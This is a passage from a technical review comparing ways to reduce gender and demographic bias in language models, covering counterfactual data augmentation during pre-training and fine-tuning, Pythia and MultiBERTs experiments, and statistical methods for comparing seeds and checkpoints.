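| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
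| Association tests that found bias (%) | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

The results are good for gender but mixed for age, perhaps because text conveys age in so many ways. CrowS-Pairs has only 87 pairs about age, too few to be conclusive, so the rise from 50.6 to 63.2 amounts to just 11 pairs.

The 16 GB comparison is more reliable because the team trained both models itself. At 160 GB, it compared FairBERTa with the public RoBERTa, which other researchers had trained, so some of the difference may come from the training runs rather than the text. FairBERTa matched RoBERTa's average accuracy on the GLUE tasks at 16 GB (both 83.3) and slightly exceeded it at 160 GB (84.7 versus 84.3).

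The team also perturbed the data used to fine-tune the models on tasks, which allows a rough comparison between perturbing data in pre-training and in fine-tuning. The next table shows the average percentage of predictions, over five tasks, that changed when the perturber altered the demographic words in the input. A model unaffected by those words would score 0.

| Fine-tuning data | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
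|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.66 | 3.57 |
| Perturbed | 4.08 | 3.39 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Perturbing only the fine-tuning data helped more than perturbing only the pre-training data. It reduced the score by 0.67 points compared with 0.50 on the 16 GB corpus, and by 1.43 compared with 1.09 on the 160 GB corpus. Qian, Ross and colleagues describe the two effects as additive. That fits the result on the 16 GB corpus, where perturbing both reduced the score by 1.36 points. On the 160 GB corpus, perturbing both reduced it by 1.47 points, hardly more than perturbing the fine-tuning data alone.

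For one known task, then, treating the fine-tuning data achieved most of the improvement and takes far less compute. Treating the pre-training data, however, still helped when the fine-tuning data was untreated, as it often will be when other people adapt a public model. Perturbed fine-tuning data also lowered average accuracy on GLUE by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

All these differences are small, at most one or two predictions in a hundred. The test favours the treated models, because the same perturber generated both their training text and the altered test inputs. RTE, a task with little training data, is an exception to the averages. Perturbed fine-tuning data never improved the RTE score and lowered it in three of the four models.

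### Small models as a test bed

Few groups can use 256 GPUs to test an idea about a corpus, so Trhlik and colleagues looked for a model that needs less compute and responds to debiasing in the same way as BERT. They chose one from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on 100 million words or fewer, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. The corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. The model they chose resembles BERT but takes about 30 GPU-hours to pre-train, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

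The small model is useful only if its results carry over to BERT, so the team first debiased fully pre-trained copies of both. The treatments included CDA, a fairness loss with elastic weight consolidation, higher dropout (switching off more of the network at random during training) and two methods that remove group directions from a model's output. The team measured how much each treatment changed a combined bias score and a combined language-ability score. The changes in the small model and in BERT had a canonical correlation of 0.981.

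Canonical correlation measures how closely a weighted mix of the two scores in one model tracks a weighted mix in the other. The weights are chosen to maximize the correlation, so it tends to be high when there are few data points. With eight data points, about the number of treatments the paper describes, two unrelated models would average about 0.68. A value of 0.981 is well above that. The team also tested a version of the small model trained for 1,500 passes through the corpus instead of 20. Its correlation with BERT was 0.796, which could easily be chance. The extra training made the small model better at language but apparently a worse stand-in for BERT.

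The correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the shifts. Researchers can therefore use the small model to find treatments worth trying on BERT, but not to predict how much effect they will have.

The team then pre-trained the small model from scratch on altered versions of its corpus. CDA made the corpus 59% larger, so they compared all the models over the same 140,000 steps. In those steps, a model made 20 passes over the original corpus but fewer than 13 over the enlarged one.

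| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided CDA | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then close to the baseline |
| Control: as many random sentences duplicated | Slightly lower | Fell as with CDA |
| Toxic sentences removed | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: as many non-toxic sentences removed | Higher than after removing toxic ones | Fell as with toxic sentences removed |
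| Toxic sentences rewritten by a large language model | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Passages rewritten by the FairBERTa perturber | Lower than with CDA | Slightly better |

As a control, the study duplicated random sentences. This reduced the model's language ability as much as CDA did, so the loss comes from repetition, not swapping. But it reduced bias only slightly, so most of CDA's effect on bias comes from swapping.

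Rewriting toxic sentences did much less than removing them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model, Llama 3.3 70B, may have added its own biases to the corpus. The instructions may also explain the result. Llama was to make each sentence non-toxic without changing its meaning, so a rewritten insult could still express the same low opinion of a group in politer words.

Removal may have worked for a less encouraging reason. Toxic sentences often mention groups of people, so removing them may leave the model with less text about those groups, and the control did not account for this. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters for harmful content make groups vulnerable to discrimination even less well represented in training data. A model that has read less about a group may show weaker stereotypes about it but serve its members less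 well.

The perturber changed 85% of the passages, nearly always for gender. Its success independently supports FairBERTa, using about one eight-hundredth of the compute. It may have outperformed CDA partly because it also changes race and produces more varied sentences.

The study has several limits:

- The models fill in hidden words, as BERT does. Most current models predict the next token, and the team says that future work should find a cheap stand-in for those.
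- The bias score averages CrowS-Pairs and part of StereoSet, both intrinsic measures in English. Small models cannot handle the more demanding tests of bias in a task.
- The check against BERT used debiasing of finished models. It is reasonable to expect similar behaviour when training from scratch, but apart from agreement with earlier studies, there is no direct evidence of it.
- The team repeated training with four seeds, and the curves hardly differed, but it did this only for CDA. The ranking of the other treatments is less certain.

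The team recommends using small models to explore methods and says that promising ones still need testing on larger models. The whole project took about 700 GPU-hours, little more than pre-training BERT once.

### Changing only the last part of pre-training

Pythia, the model family that Yahia and colleagues used to study when bias appears, was also the subject of the best-known experiment on stepping in partway. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every model in the family on the same text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. Anyone can therefore go back to a checkpoint and replay the rest of its training with one thing changed. The team used this to change the pronouns:

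1. They loaded a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end of the 300-billion-token run. They also loaded the optimizer state, a record of recent updates that helps to set the size of the next ones. Without it, the replay would differ from the original run even on identical text.
2. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text that remained.
3. They trained on this text in its original order.
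4. They compared the result with the original model, which had seen the same text with its pronouns unchanged.

They did this for four model sizes and also tried a longer intervention on one of them. The GPU-hours below are the same shares of the published total for each full run.

| Model | Part of pre-training changed | Approximate cost of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | Last 7% (21 billion tokens) | 36 GPU-hours |
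| 410 million | Last 7% | 180 GPU-hours |
| 1.4 billion | Last 7% | 500 GPU-hours |
| 1.4 billion | Last 21% (63 billion tokens) | 1,500 GPU-hours |
| 6.9 billion | Last 7% | 2,300 GPU-hours |

Every intervention reduced bias on both tests. The first was a multiple-choice version of WinoBias, in which the model chooses "him" or "her" to stand for an occupation in a sentence. A model that always gives the stereotyped answer scores 1, and one with no preference scores 0.5. The largest model went from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite one. On the second test, the revised CrowS-Pairs, the score also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started more biased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, barely changed.

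Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the patterns in their training text more thoroughly, including both the original stereotypes and the altered pronouns. If so, the same change to the data will have a greater effect on a larger model, and experiments on small models will underestimate that effect.

Bias appears very early in pre-training, but changing the last 7% of the text still reversed a large model's answers. This weakens the argument that debiasing has to begin before bias forms. Unusually large updates cannot explain the reversal, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, had fallen to about 11% of its peak by then.

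It is less clear what the models learned. The team changed "he" to "she" and left "she" alone, whereas two-sided CDA would have balanced the pronouns, so for billions of tokens the models saw almost no masculine pronouns. They may have learned to prefer feminine ones everywhere. If half the WinoBias items have "her" as the stereotyped answer, a model that always chose "her" would score 0.5 and look unbiased. The largest model scored below 0.5, so it must have learned something more, but a general preference for feminine pronouns could explain much of the improvement in the others. Separate scores for "him" and "her" items would show whether it does.

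LAMBADA is also a poor test for the most likely side effect, because a model that had started to call men "she" could still predict the last word of most passages. Anyone who repeats the experiment should use two-sided swaps and check that the model still uses the right pronoun when a sentence makes the person's gender clear.

The Pythia intervention is close to continued pre-training, since the models had already completed 93% of their run. One practical difference is that a developer who resumes a run partway can keep its original learning rate schedule, while one who continues from a finished model has to choose a new schedule. A low rate may change the model too little, and a high one may cause forgetting.

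### How early to step in

No published experiment has applied the same measure against demographic bias at several points in pre-training. The closest evidence comes from work on harmful requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pre-trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Their intervention added examples of refusing harmful requests, along with harmful web text that they had rewritten to explain the dangers. It began at the start of training for one model, after 20% of training for another and after 60% for a third. The models saw only safe text until the intervention began, and the fourth saw only safe text throughout.

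With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the intervention started 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training, and the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. But when the team tagged harmful text during training and then, during generation, discarded continuations likely to lead to the tag, starting at the beginning worked best. The earliest start also did not harm general ability. That model averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for the model that saw only safe text.

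These results do not isolate the effect of timing, because a model that starts earlier also trains on more of the added text. They also concern whether a model helps with harmful requests rather than whether it stereotypes. But they show that the best starting point can depend on how people will use the finished model, so starting earlier may not always be better.

### When a cleaner corpus makes later treatment harder

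The poor result for the model that saw only safe text fits with an earlier finding by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 20 billion tokens of clean, filtered web text, and trained others on the same text plus toxic posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up 5% to 25% of the total. The team trained each version with two seeds.

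Their reasoning is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal representations. They define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other concept:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each concept is represented by a vector v of length 1. If the vectors for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech, so detoxifying it damages its language. In a toy model, rare concepts overlapped more with others, and more examples reduced the overlap. The OLMo results were consistent with this, since a simple classifier detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained on data containing 25% 4chan posts.

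The team then applied the same treatments to models trained on different corpora. The table shows how toxic their output was on prompts about demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering changes the model's activations during generation along the directions associated with toxicity.

| Treatment | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
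| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean-text model given the same treatment. DPO lowered the toxicity score by 22 points in the 4chan model but by only 2.5 points in the other, so testing DPO on just one of them would lead to a very different conclusion about the method than testing it on the other.

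Weakly steering the model trained on 4chan gave less toxic output than strongly steering the clean one, with a better language-modelling loss (2.65 against 2.88), so the gain did not simply come from damaging the model. Strongly steering the 4chan model was a worse trade-off because it raised the loss to 3.23. With steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data and rose at higher shares. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

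Trhlik and colleagues' finding that removing toxic text reduces bias is compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Both studies found that base models trained on cleaner text did better before any further treatment. Only Li and colleagues then treated the models, and they measured toxic language, not stereotypes. Nobody has yet shown that a model with stronger gender stereotypes is easier to debias.

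The objection also applies more to filtering than to the swapping used in CDA. Filtering can remove nearly everything a model could learn about a concept, including how to recognise it. CDA keeps the text about doctors, nurses, men and women, and changes only how often each occupation appears with each gender. A developer who expects to use post-training should therefore be more cautious about removing text than rebalancing it, and should compare candidate corpora both before and after post-training.

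## Comparing the two routes in one experiment

Studies of fine-tuning and of training from scratch have mostly used different models, text and tests, so nobody can tell from them which route reduces bias more. A direct test has to use the same data and scoring for both routes. Sellam and colleagues did this in 2021 with MultiBERTs, their 25 copies of BERT-base. They trained the finished copies further on CDA text, and they also trained new copies on CDA text from scratch. These models are small, with about 110 million parameters each, and they fill in hidden words instead of generating text.

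They introduce the problem with an invented example. A model has a bias score of 0.35, and further training with some treatment lowers it to 0.25. A new model trained from scratch with the same treatment scores 0.30. Further training looks better, but with only one model per route, the new model may have had an unlucky seed.

### The design

| Group | Number of models | Training | Approximate compute per model |
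|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25 | 2 million steps on ordinary text | 1,728 TPU-hours |
| Further training | The same 25 | 50,000 more steps on CDA text | 43 more TPU-hours |
| From scratch | 25 new ones | 2 million steps on CDA text | 1,728 TPU-hours |

The figure of 43 TPU-hours is based on each step taking as long as in the original run. Both treatments used the gender-swapped data that Webster and colleagues had prepared a year earlier.

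The team measured bias with Winogender, which has 60 occupations and 720 sentences. BERT cannot resolve pronouns by itself, so they froze its weights and trained a small network to resolve them from BERT's internal representations. This network also depends on a random seed, so they trained five for each copy of BERT. The bias score is again r, the correlation between a system's pronoun choices and employment statistics.

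### The results

| Comparison | r in the first group | r in the second group | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then further training | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Further training, then from scratch | 0.256 | 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |

(The further-trained models have two slightly different averages because each comparison used its own random resampling.)

Further training clearly reduced the correlation. Training from scratch gave an even lower average, but the difference between the two routes was not statistically significant. Accuracy on Winogender was about 62% in all three groups, so the lower bias scores did not come from worse performance on the task.

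Further training achieved about 70% of the total reduction, from 0.423 to 0.192, with a fortieth as many steps on CDA text. That is efficient for a developer who already has the base model. A developer who has yet to train one would save no steps, because training the base model and then training it further takes slightly more steps in total than training on CDA text from the start.

### The spread between seeds

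Depending on the pre-training seed, r ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 after further training. Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points among the base models, so a researcher who chose a copy by its accuracy would have known little about its bias.

Some of the spread comes from the small networks that resolve the pronouns. To separate their effect from that of the pre-training seed, the team averaged the five results for each copy of BERT. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, whereas the team would expect 0.05 if the pre-training seed made no difference. The team also trained 25 networks on each of five copies. Two of these copies, which differed only in their seed, had average scores of 0.368 and 0.571, a gap of 0.203, which is larger than the average effect of the CDA treatment.

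Suppose a researcher applies CDA to the more biased of these two copies and the treatment has its average effect, lowering the score from 0.571 to 0.409. If the researcher then compares the treated copy with the other, untreated copy, which scores 0.368, CDA appears to have made the bias worse.

### The Multi-Bootstrap, step by step

A bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand. Sellam and colleagues devised a version, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for the choice of seeds and the choice of test items together. For the bias scores, it works like this:

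1. Draw 25 seeds from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Calculate r for each drawn model on the drawn occupations, and average the results over the models.
4. Do the same for the other group of models, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

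Each repetition gives one resampled difference:

δ* = average r* of the treated models − average r* of the comparison models

The spread of the 1,000 values of δ* shows how uncertain the real difference is. The p-value is the share of those values for which the treatment brings no improvement, so a p of 0.001 means that about one resample in 1,000 showed no improvement.

Sellam and colleagues' proof for the method covers scores that are averages over test items, such as accuracy. The correlation r is not such an average, so the proof does not cover it. They conjecture that the method works for other well-behaved scores too, which is plausible.

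### Why only one comparison is paired

Each further-trained model started as one of the base models, so the two form a natural pair. In this comparison, the Multi-Bootstrap draws the same seeds for both groups. A copy of BERT that starts with a high r will usually still have a fairly high r after treatment, and comparing it with itself removes that shared variation. In terms of variance:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

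The more closely the treated scores (A) follow the untreated ones (B), the larger the covariance and the more certain the difference.

An experiment might have only two base models, which score 0.6 and 0.2 before treatment and 0.4 and 0.1 after it. Both improved. If each resample draws the same base models for the treated and untreated groups, the difference always lies between −0.2 and −0.1. If it draws them separately, it may compare the treated 0.4 with the untreated 0.2, and the treatment will seem to have raised the score by 0.2.

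The models trained from scratch have no such partners, because none of them began as one of the further-trained models. The Multi-Bootstrap therefore draws seeds separately for the two groups but uses the same occupations for both. This treats the errors from the seeds as unrelated between the groups. If they were positively related, the method would overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

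### Why resampling only the seeds gives a smaller p

The team also compared the two routes while resampling only the seeds or only the occupations.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |

The difference hardly changes between rows, but the p-value does, because the rows differ in what is resampled. Resampling only the seeds keeps the 60 occupations fixed, so the p of 0.005 means that new training runs would very probably give the same ranking on this exact list. A conclusion about occupations in general also has to allow for the possibility that another list would have given a different result.

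Sixty occupations is a small sample for estimating a correlation. For a single model with an r of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.12. Some of this error cancels when both groups are tested on the same occupations, but evidently not all of it.

The middle row leaves out the uncertainty from the seeds, and p is still 0.053. Training hundreds more models would therefore not have brought p below the usual threshold of 0.05 unless the estimated difference also changed. A test with more occupations would help more and take far fewer resources.

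### What "not significant" means here

A p of 0.132 means that training from scratch did no better than fine-tuning in 13% of the resamples. It does not mean that the two routes work equally well, or that there is a 13% chance that they do. The test is also one-sided, so it can only detect an advantage for training from scratch. A researcher with no prior view about which route would win should use a two-sided test, which would roughly double the p-value.

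The range of plausible differences is more informative. If the resampled differences are roughly normally distributed, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.05. At one end of this interval, training from scratch lowers r about twice as much as further training did, and at the other it lowers r slightly less. To show that the routes are equivalent, a team would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then obtain an interval entirely within that limit.

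Comparing a single model from each route would be much less reliable. The seeds-only result implies that the route that is worse on average would score better about three times in ten, even if both models were tested on the same 60 occupations.

### Other differences between the groups

The experiment has no control copies of BERT trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, so some of the fall in r from 0.423 to 0.261 could come from further training itself. If ordinary text had lowered r by 0.05, for example, the effect of CDA would be 0.11 instead of 0.16. This possibility deserves attention because *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that gender bias in models like BERT kept changing with the number of training steps even after the loss had levelled off. Averaging over 25 models would remove most random fluctuation,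 but not a general drift in one direction.

The from-scratch models do have an untreated control, since the base models also trained for 2 million steps from random weights. But the comparison is imperfect because the base models had to fill in up to 80 hidden tokens in each sequence, and the from-scratch models only 20, a setting the team took from Webster and colleagues. The from-scratch models therefore had fewer predictions to learn from. Their similar accuracy suggests this did little harm on Winogender, but the difference could still have affected the bias score.

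### One-sided CDA and over-correction

Webster and colleagues tried CDA on both routes in 2020, but used the one-sided version for further training and the two-sided version for training from scratch. The one-sided runs moved the bias scores more but sometimes over-corrected, pushing r below zero.

The paper gives no figures for the one-sided runs, so it is unclear how often this over-correction happened or how large it was. Its main results use the two-sided version, which suggests that version was steadier, but the paper does not demonstrate this. The comparison also cannot show whether the starting point made any difference, because the over-correction could come entirely from the one-sided text.

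Over-correction also makes averages misleading. If one model has an r of 0.3 and another −0.3, their mean is 0 although neither is unbiased. Anyone who reports an average over several seeds should show the individual scores too. This problem does not explain the MultiBERTs result for further training, because those scores stayed between 0.0 and 0.4.

Webster and colleagues also tested two-sided CDA on an already trained model, the large version of BERT, by swapping first names that begin with A to M. They measured the results with DisCo, a test in which the model completes sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college". The score is the average number of completions per sentence template that differ significantly between male and female names, so lower is better.

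| Names in the test | Untreated | Swapped for a name of the same gender | Swapped for a name of the opposite gender | Swapped for a name of random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to M (swapped in training) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| N to Z (not swapped) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Random swaps worked best, and part of the benefit extended to names that the treatment had not touched. Same-gender swaps are close to an untreated control, because replacing "Maria" with "Anna" does nothing to balance the genders. Yet they lowered the score on the swapped names as much as replacing "Maria" with a man's name did. If the only comparison had been with the untreated model, the whole fall from 3.9 to 2.6 would have seemed to come from the change of gender.

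### When the method and the starting point change together

The same paper's main results cover two methods, CDA and higher dropout, but are easy to misread as a direct comparison of the two. The table shows some of the scores for the large version of BERT. The similarity test checks whether a model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and correlates the difference in ratings with employment statistics.

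| Test | Public model | Higher dropout | Two-sided CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | Finished model | Random weights |
| Training steps with the treatment | – | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Coreference, r | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Similarity, r | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| DisCo, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Coreference, F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Similarity, agreement with human ratings | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

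Dropout did better on coreference and names, while CDA did better on the similarity test and kept more of the model's ability. But the CDA model learned the language from balanced text over a whole training run, while dropout was applied to a finished model for a tenth as many steps. The greater loss of ability with dropout could come from the method, the starting point or both. To find out, the team would have needed two more models, one with CDA applied to the finished model and one trained with higher dropout from the first step.

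The dropout column also shows the best result from the team's search over dropout settings, which tends to make the method look better than it is. The search included BERT's normal settings, and a run with those would have been an untreated control, differing from the public model only in its 100,000 extra training steps. However, the table compares dropout only with the public model.

The paper's error margins come from fitting the same pre-trained model to each task five times, so they don't include variation between pre-training seeds. Even without that variation, the standard deviation for CDA on the similarity test was 0.21, far larger than the average score of 0.06. On ALBERT, the ranking of the two treatments on coreference was reversed.

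### Attempts since 2021

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared CDA during pre-training with CDA applied afterwards, again on the large version of BERT. They scored the model's output and measured how easily a simple classifier could recover a person's gender from the model's internal representation of a biography.

| Measure | Untreated | CDA after pre-training | CDA during pre-training |
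|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable gender in the last layer (lower means harder to recover) | 23.08 | 20.34 | 11.98 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal 50) | 55.3 | 56.9 | 53.8 |
| StereoSet, combined score (ideal 100) | 64.0 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| DiFair, gender neutrality (ideal 100) | 58.7 | 84.6 | 84.3 |

The two routes produce models that differ greatly inside but score nearly the same on StereoSet and DiFair. The gap on CrowS-Pairs is small, and the benchmark has so few gender pairs that the gap doesn't mean much. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that effective debiasing has to take place during training. Their results support this if the aim is to remove information about gender, but a model needs some of that information to use the right pronouns, and it can have the information without stereotyping. They also report only one model for each treatment, so the random seed may account for part of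 the difference.

No one appears to have repeated the full MultiBERTs comparison on larger generative models. In the closest experiment, Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns in the last part of Pythia's pre-training data. They tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and had a good untreated control, but they did not train a model on the altered text from the start. Trhlik and colleagues applied CDA on both routes to the same small architecture, but they fine-tuned the finished models on 10 million words of Wikipedia and trained from scratch on a different corpus of 100 million words, so the two results are not comparable. More recent work on CDA, such as *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, fine-tunes finished models, including GPT-2.

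A team repeating the comparison would not have to train the base models, because *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. Yahia and colleagues scored the ten versions with 410 million parameters and found a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs overall. If each route had ten models and the spread were similar after debiasing, variation between seeds would add a margin of error of only about 1.1 points to the difference between the routes, not counting uncertainty from the choice of test items.

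Judging by Pythia's published training compute, training ten new models of that size would take roughly 26,000 GPU-hours, or about $52,000 at $2 per hour. Giving the ten existing models 2.5% more training, once on CDA text and once on ordinary text, would add about 1,300 GPU-hours. The total would be a large expense for a small research group but a very small one for a frontier laboratory. The models would still be far smaller than those most people now use.

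### A checklist for a fair comparison

A complete experiment has four groups of models:

| Starting point | Ordinary text | CDA text |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Untreated control | Treated |
| Random weights | Untreated control | Treated |

The effect of debiasing on each route is the difference between the two groups in its row, and the difference between those two effects shows how the routes compare. The same design works for a fairness loss, with its weight λ set to 0 in the control groups.

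1. **Same data.** Use the same swapped text on both routes, and the same version of CDA. Keep other settings equal too, such as the number of hidden tokens per sequence. Where a setting has to differ, as the learning rate may, give the control the same setting as the treated model.

2. **Stated compute.** Report the steps, tokens and GPU-hours for each route, including trial runs. Say whether the total includes the cost of the base model, since this can decide which route looks cheaper.

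3. **Untreated controls for both routes.** Train each control for as many steps as the treated model. A public checkpoint is not a sufficient control for a model that has had further training.

4. **Several seeds.** Compare each further-trained model with its own starting checkpoint and its own control. Resample the seeds and the test items together, and publish the score for every seed. A team that can afford only one checkpoint should limit its conclusions to that checkpoint.

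5. **Ability scores beside bias scores.** Test general language ability and the skills closest to the bias, such as correct pronoun use. If one route reduces bias more but also damages the model more, adjust the strength of the treatments and compare them again at a similar level of ability.

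## How the choice of checkpoint changes the measured effect

Two teams can apply the same fairness loss at the same strength for the same number of steps and report very different reductions in bias if they start from different checkpoints. One checkpoint may have been more biased before the debiasing, or the same training may have changed one model more than the other.

### A toy model

The effect of the starting value is easiest to see in a model with only one number. This is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Let b be the model's bias, and let training minimise

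L = ½(b − 0.4)² + ½b²

Here ½(b − 0.4)² stands for the language-modelling loss, which is lowest at b = 0.4 because the training text contains that much bias. The fairness loss, ½b² with λ = 1, is lowest at b = 0. Their sum is lowest halfway between, at b = 0.2.

Each training step moves b against the slope of the loss, 2b − 0.4, multiplied by a step size of 0.05. This removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.2, so after n steps from a start at b₀:

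bₙ = 0.2 + (b₀ − 0.2) × 0.9ⁿ

An untreated control has no fairness loss, so it moves toward 0.4 instead, covering a twentieth of the remaining distance at each step.

| Start | Treated, 10 steps | Change from start | Control, 10 steps | Treated minus control, 10 steps | Treated, 50 steps | Treated minus control, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.339 | −0.261 | 0.520 | −0.180 | 0.202 | −0.213 |
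| 0.4 | 0.270 | −0.130 | 0.400 | −0.130 | 0.201 | −0.199 |
| 0.3 | 0.235 | −0.065 | 0.340 | −0.105 | 0.201 | −0.192 |
| 0 | 0.130 | +0.130 | 0.161 | −0.030 | 0.199 | −0.170 |

After 10 steps, the model that started at 0.4 is still well above the one that started at 0, although both had the same loss. After 50 steps, both are almost exactly at 0.2. The result of a short run therefore still depends on its starting point.

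Starting from a more biased checkpoint also produces a larger drop. In 10 steps, b falls by 0.26 when it starts at 0.6 but by only 0.07 when it starts at 0.3. The drops also differ as percentages of the starting value (43% and 22%). Both runs cover 65% of the distance to 0.2, where b would eventually settle, but in a real experiment nobody knows that value in advance.

The start at 0 represents training from scratch. Its bias rises from 0 to 0.130, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the fairness loss had created bias. Training from scratch has no useful starting measurement, so the effect is visible only in comparison with an untreated control, whose bias reaches 0.161 after 10 steps and 0.369 after 50.

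A control also matters for finished models. Bias fell by 0.261 from 0.6, but ordinary training on this text, without any fairness loss, would have produced 0.080 of that drop because the model started out more biased than the text.

### Where real networks differ

A real network's loss has many low points, unlike the toy model's. Two models with different starting weights may settle at different ones, so training longer does not guarantee that the effect of the starting weights will disappear. Bias can also be measured in more than one way. Teams usually report a benchmark score, while the fairness loss acts on something else, such as the probabilities of listed words.

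Some debiasing objectives keep pushing the model in the same direction even after it is close to neutral. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The stereotype score kept falling as training continued, so without careful control the bias would have reversed. With such an objective, the number of training steps largely determines the measured effect.

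Measured scores also contain chance error, which the toy model leaves out. If a team picks the checkpoint with the highest bias score out of several, chance error probably raised that score. The score will tend to fall on new test items even without debiasing.

### Model family and size

The two sizes of ALBERT that Webster and colleagues tested were equally accurate at coreference, with an F1 of 0.92. But the correlation between their pronoun choices and employment statistics was 0.28 for the base version and 0.50 for the large one. A treatment that brought both correlations down to 0.20 would seem almost four times as effective on the large version.

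Size does not reliably predict bias. In four sizes of BERT, from smallest to largest, r was 0.28, 0.28, 0.43 and 0.37. The smaller and larger versions of ALBERT both had an r of 0.64 on the sentence-similarity test, and the larger one was slightly less biased on DisCo with first names (3.1 against 3.7).

The same treatment can also require different settings and have different effects depending on the model. BERT normally trains with dropout of 0.10, and Webster and colleagues got their best results by raising it to 0.15 for one part of the network and 0.20 for another. The public ALBERT models had no dropout, and the best setting for them was 0.05. On DisCo with first names, higher dropout lowered the large BERT's score from 3.4 to 0.7 but raised the large ALBERT's score from 3.1 to 3.9.

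Meade and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing five techniques on the smaller versions of four models. Three were CDA, dropout and Self-Debias, and the other two edit a model's internal representations. SentenceDebias estimates a gender direction from pairs of sentences with the gendered words swapped, then subtracts it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to predict gender from the representation, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. The table shows the change in each model's stereotype score on the gender part of StereoSet, with the starting score in brackets. All four models started above 50, so a negative number is an improvement.

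| Technique | BERT (60.3) | ALBERT (59.9) | RoBERTa (66.3) | GPT-2 (62.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −0.7 | −4.1 | −1.9 | +1.4 |
| Dropout | +0.4 | −1.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| INLP | −3.0 | −1.9 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| SentenceDebias | −0.9 | −1.6 | −3.6 | −6.6 |
| Self-Debias | −0.9 | +1.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 |

A team that tested only ALBERT would recommend CDA, while a team that tested only GPT-2 would recommend SentenceDebias and report that CDA makes bias worse. The toy model's prediction about biased starting points is only partly correct. RoBERTa had the highest starting score but showed the largest drop with only one of the five techniques. Trhlik and colleagues found more agreement between BERT and their small model, but those two have similar designs.

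CDA greatly improved ALBERT's stereotype score, but it also lowered the model's language modelling score from 89.8 to 77.1, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less. Meade and colleagues did not train a control model without a debiasing method, but their dropout runs can serve as a rough control because they used the same amount of Wikipedia text and the same 2,000 steps, without swapping any words. Over three runs, ALBERT's stereotype score averaged 56.9 after CDA and 57.4 after dropout, so most of its improvement probably did not depend on swapping. RoBERTa's score averaged 64.0 after CDA and 66.2 after dropout, from a starting score of 66.3, so nearly all of its improvement depended on the swapped text.

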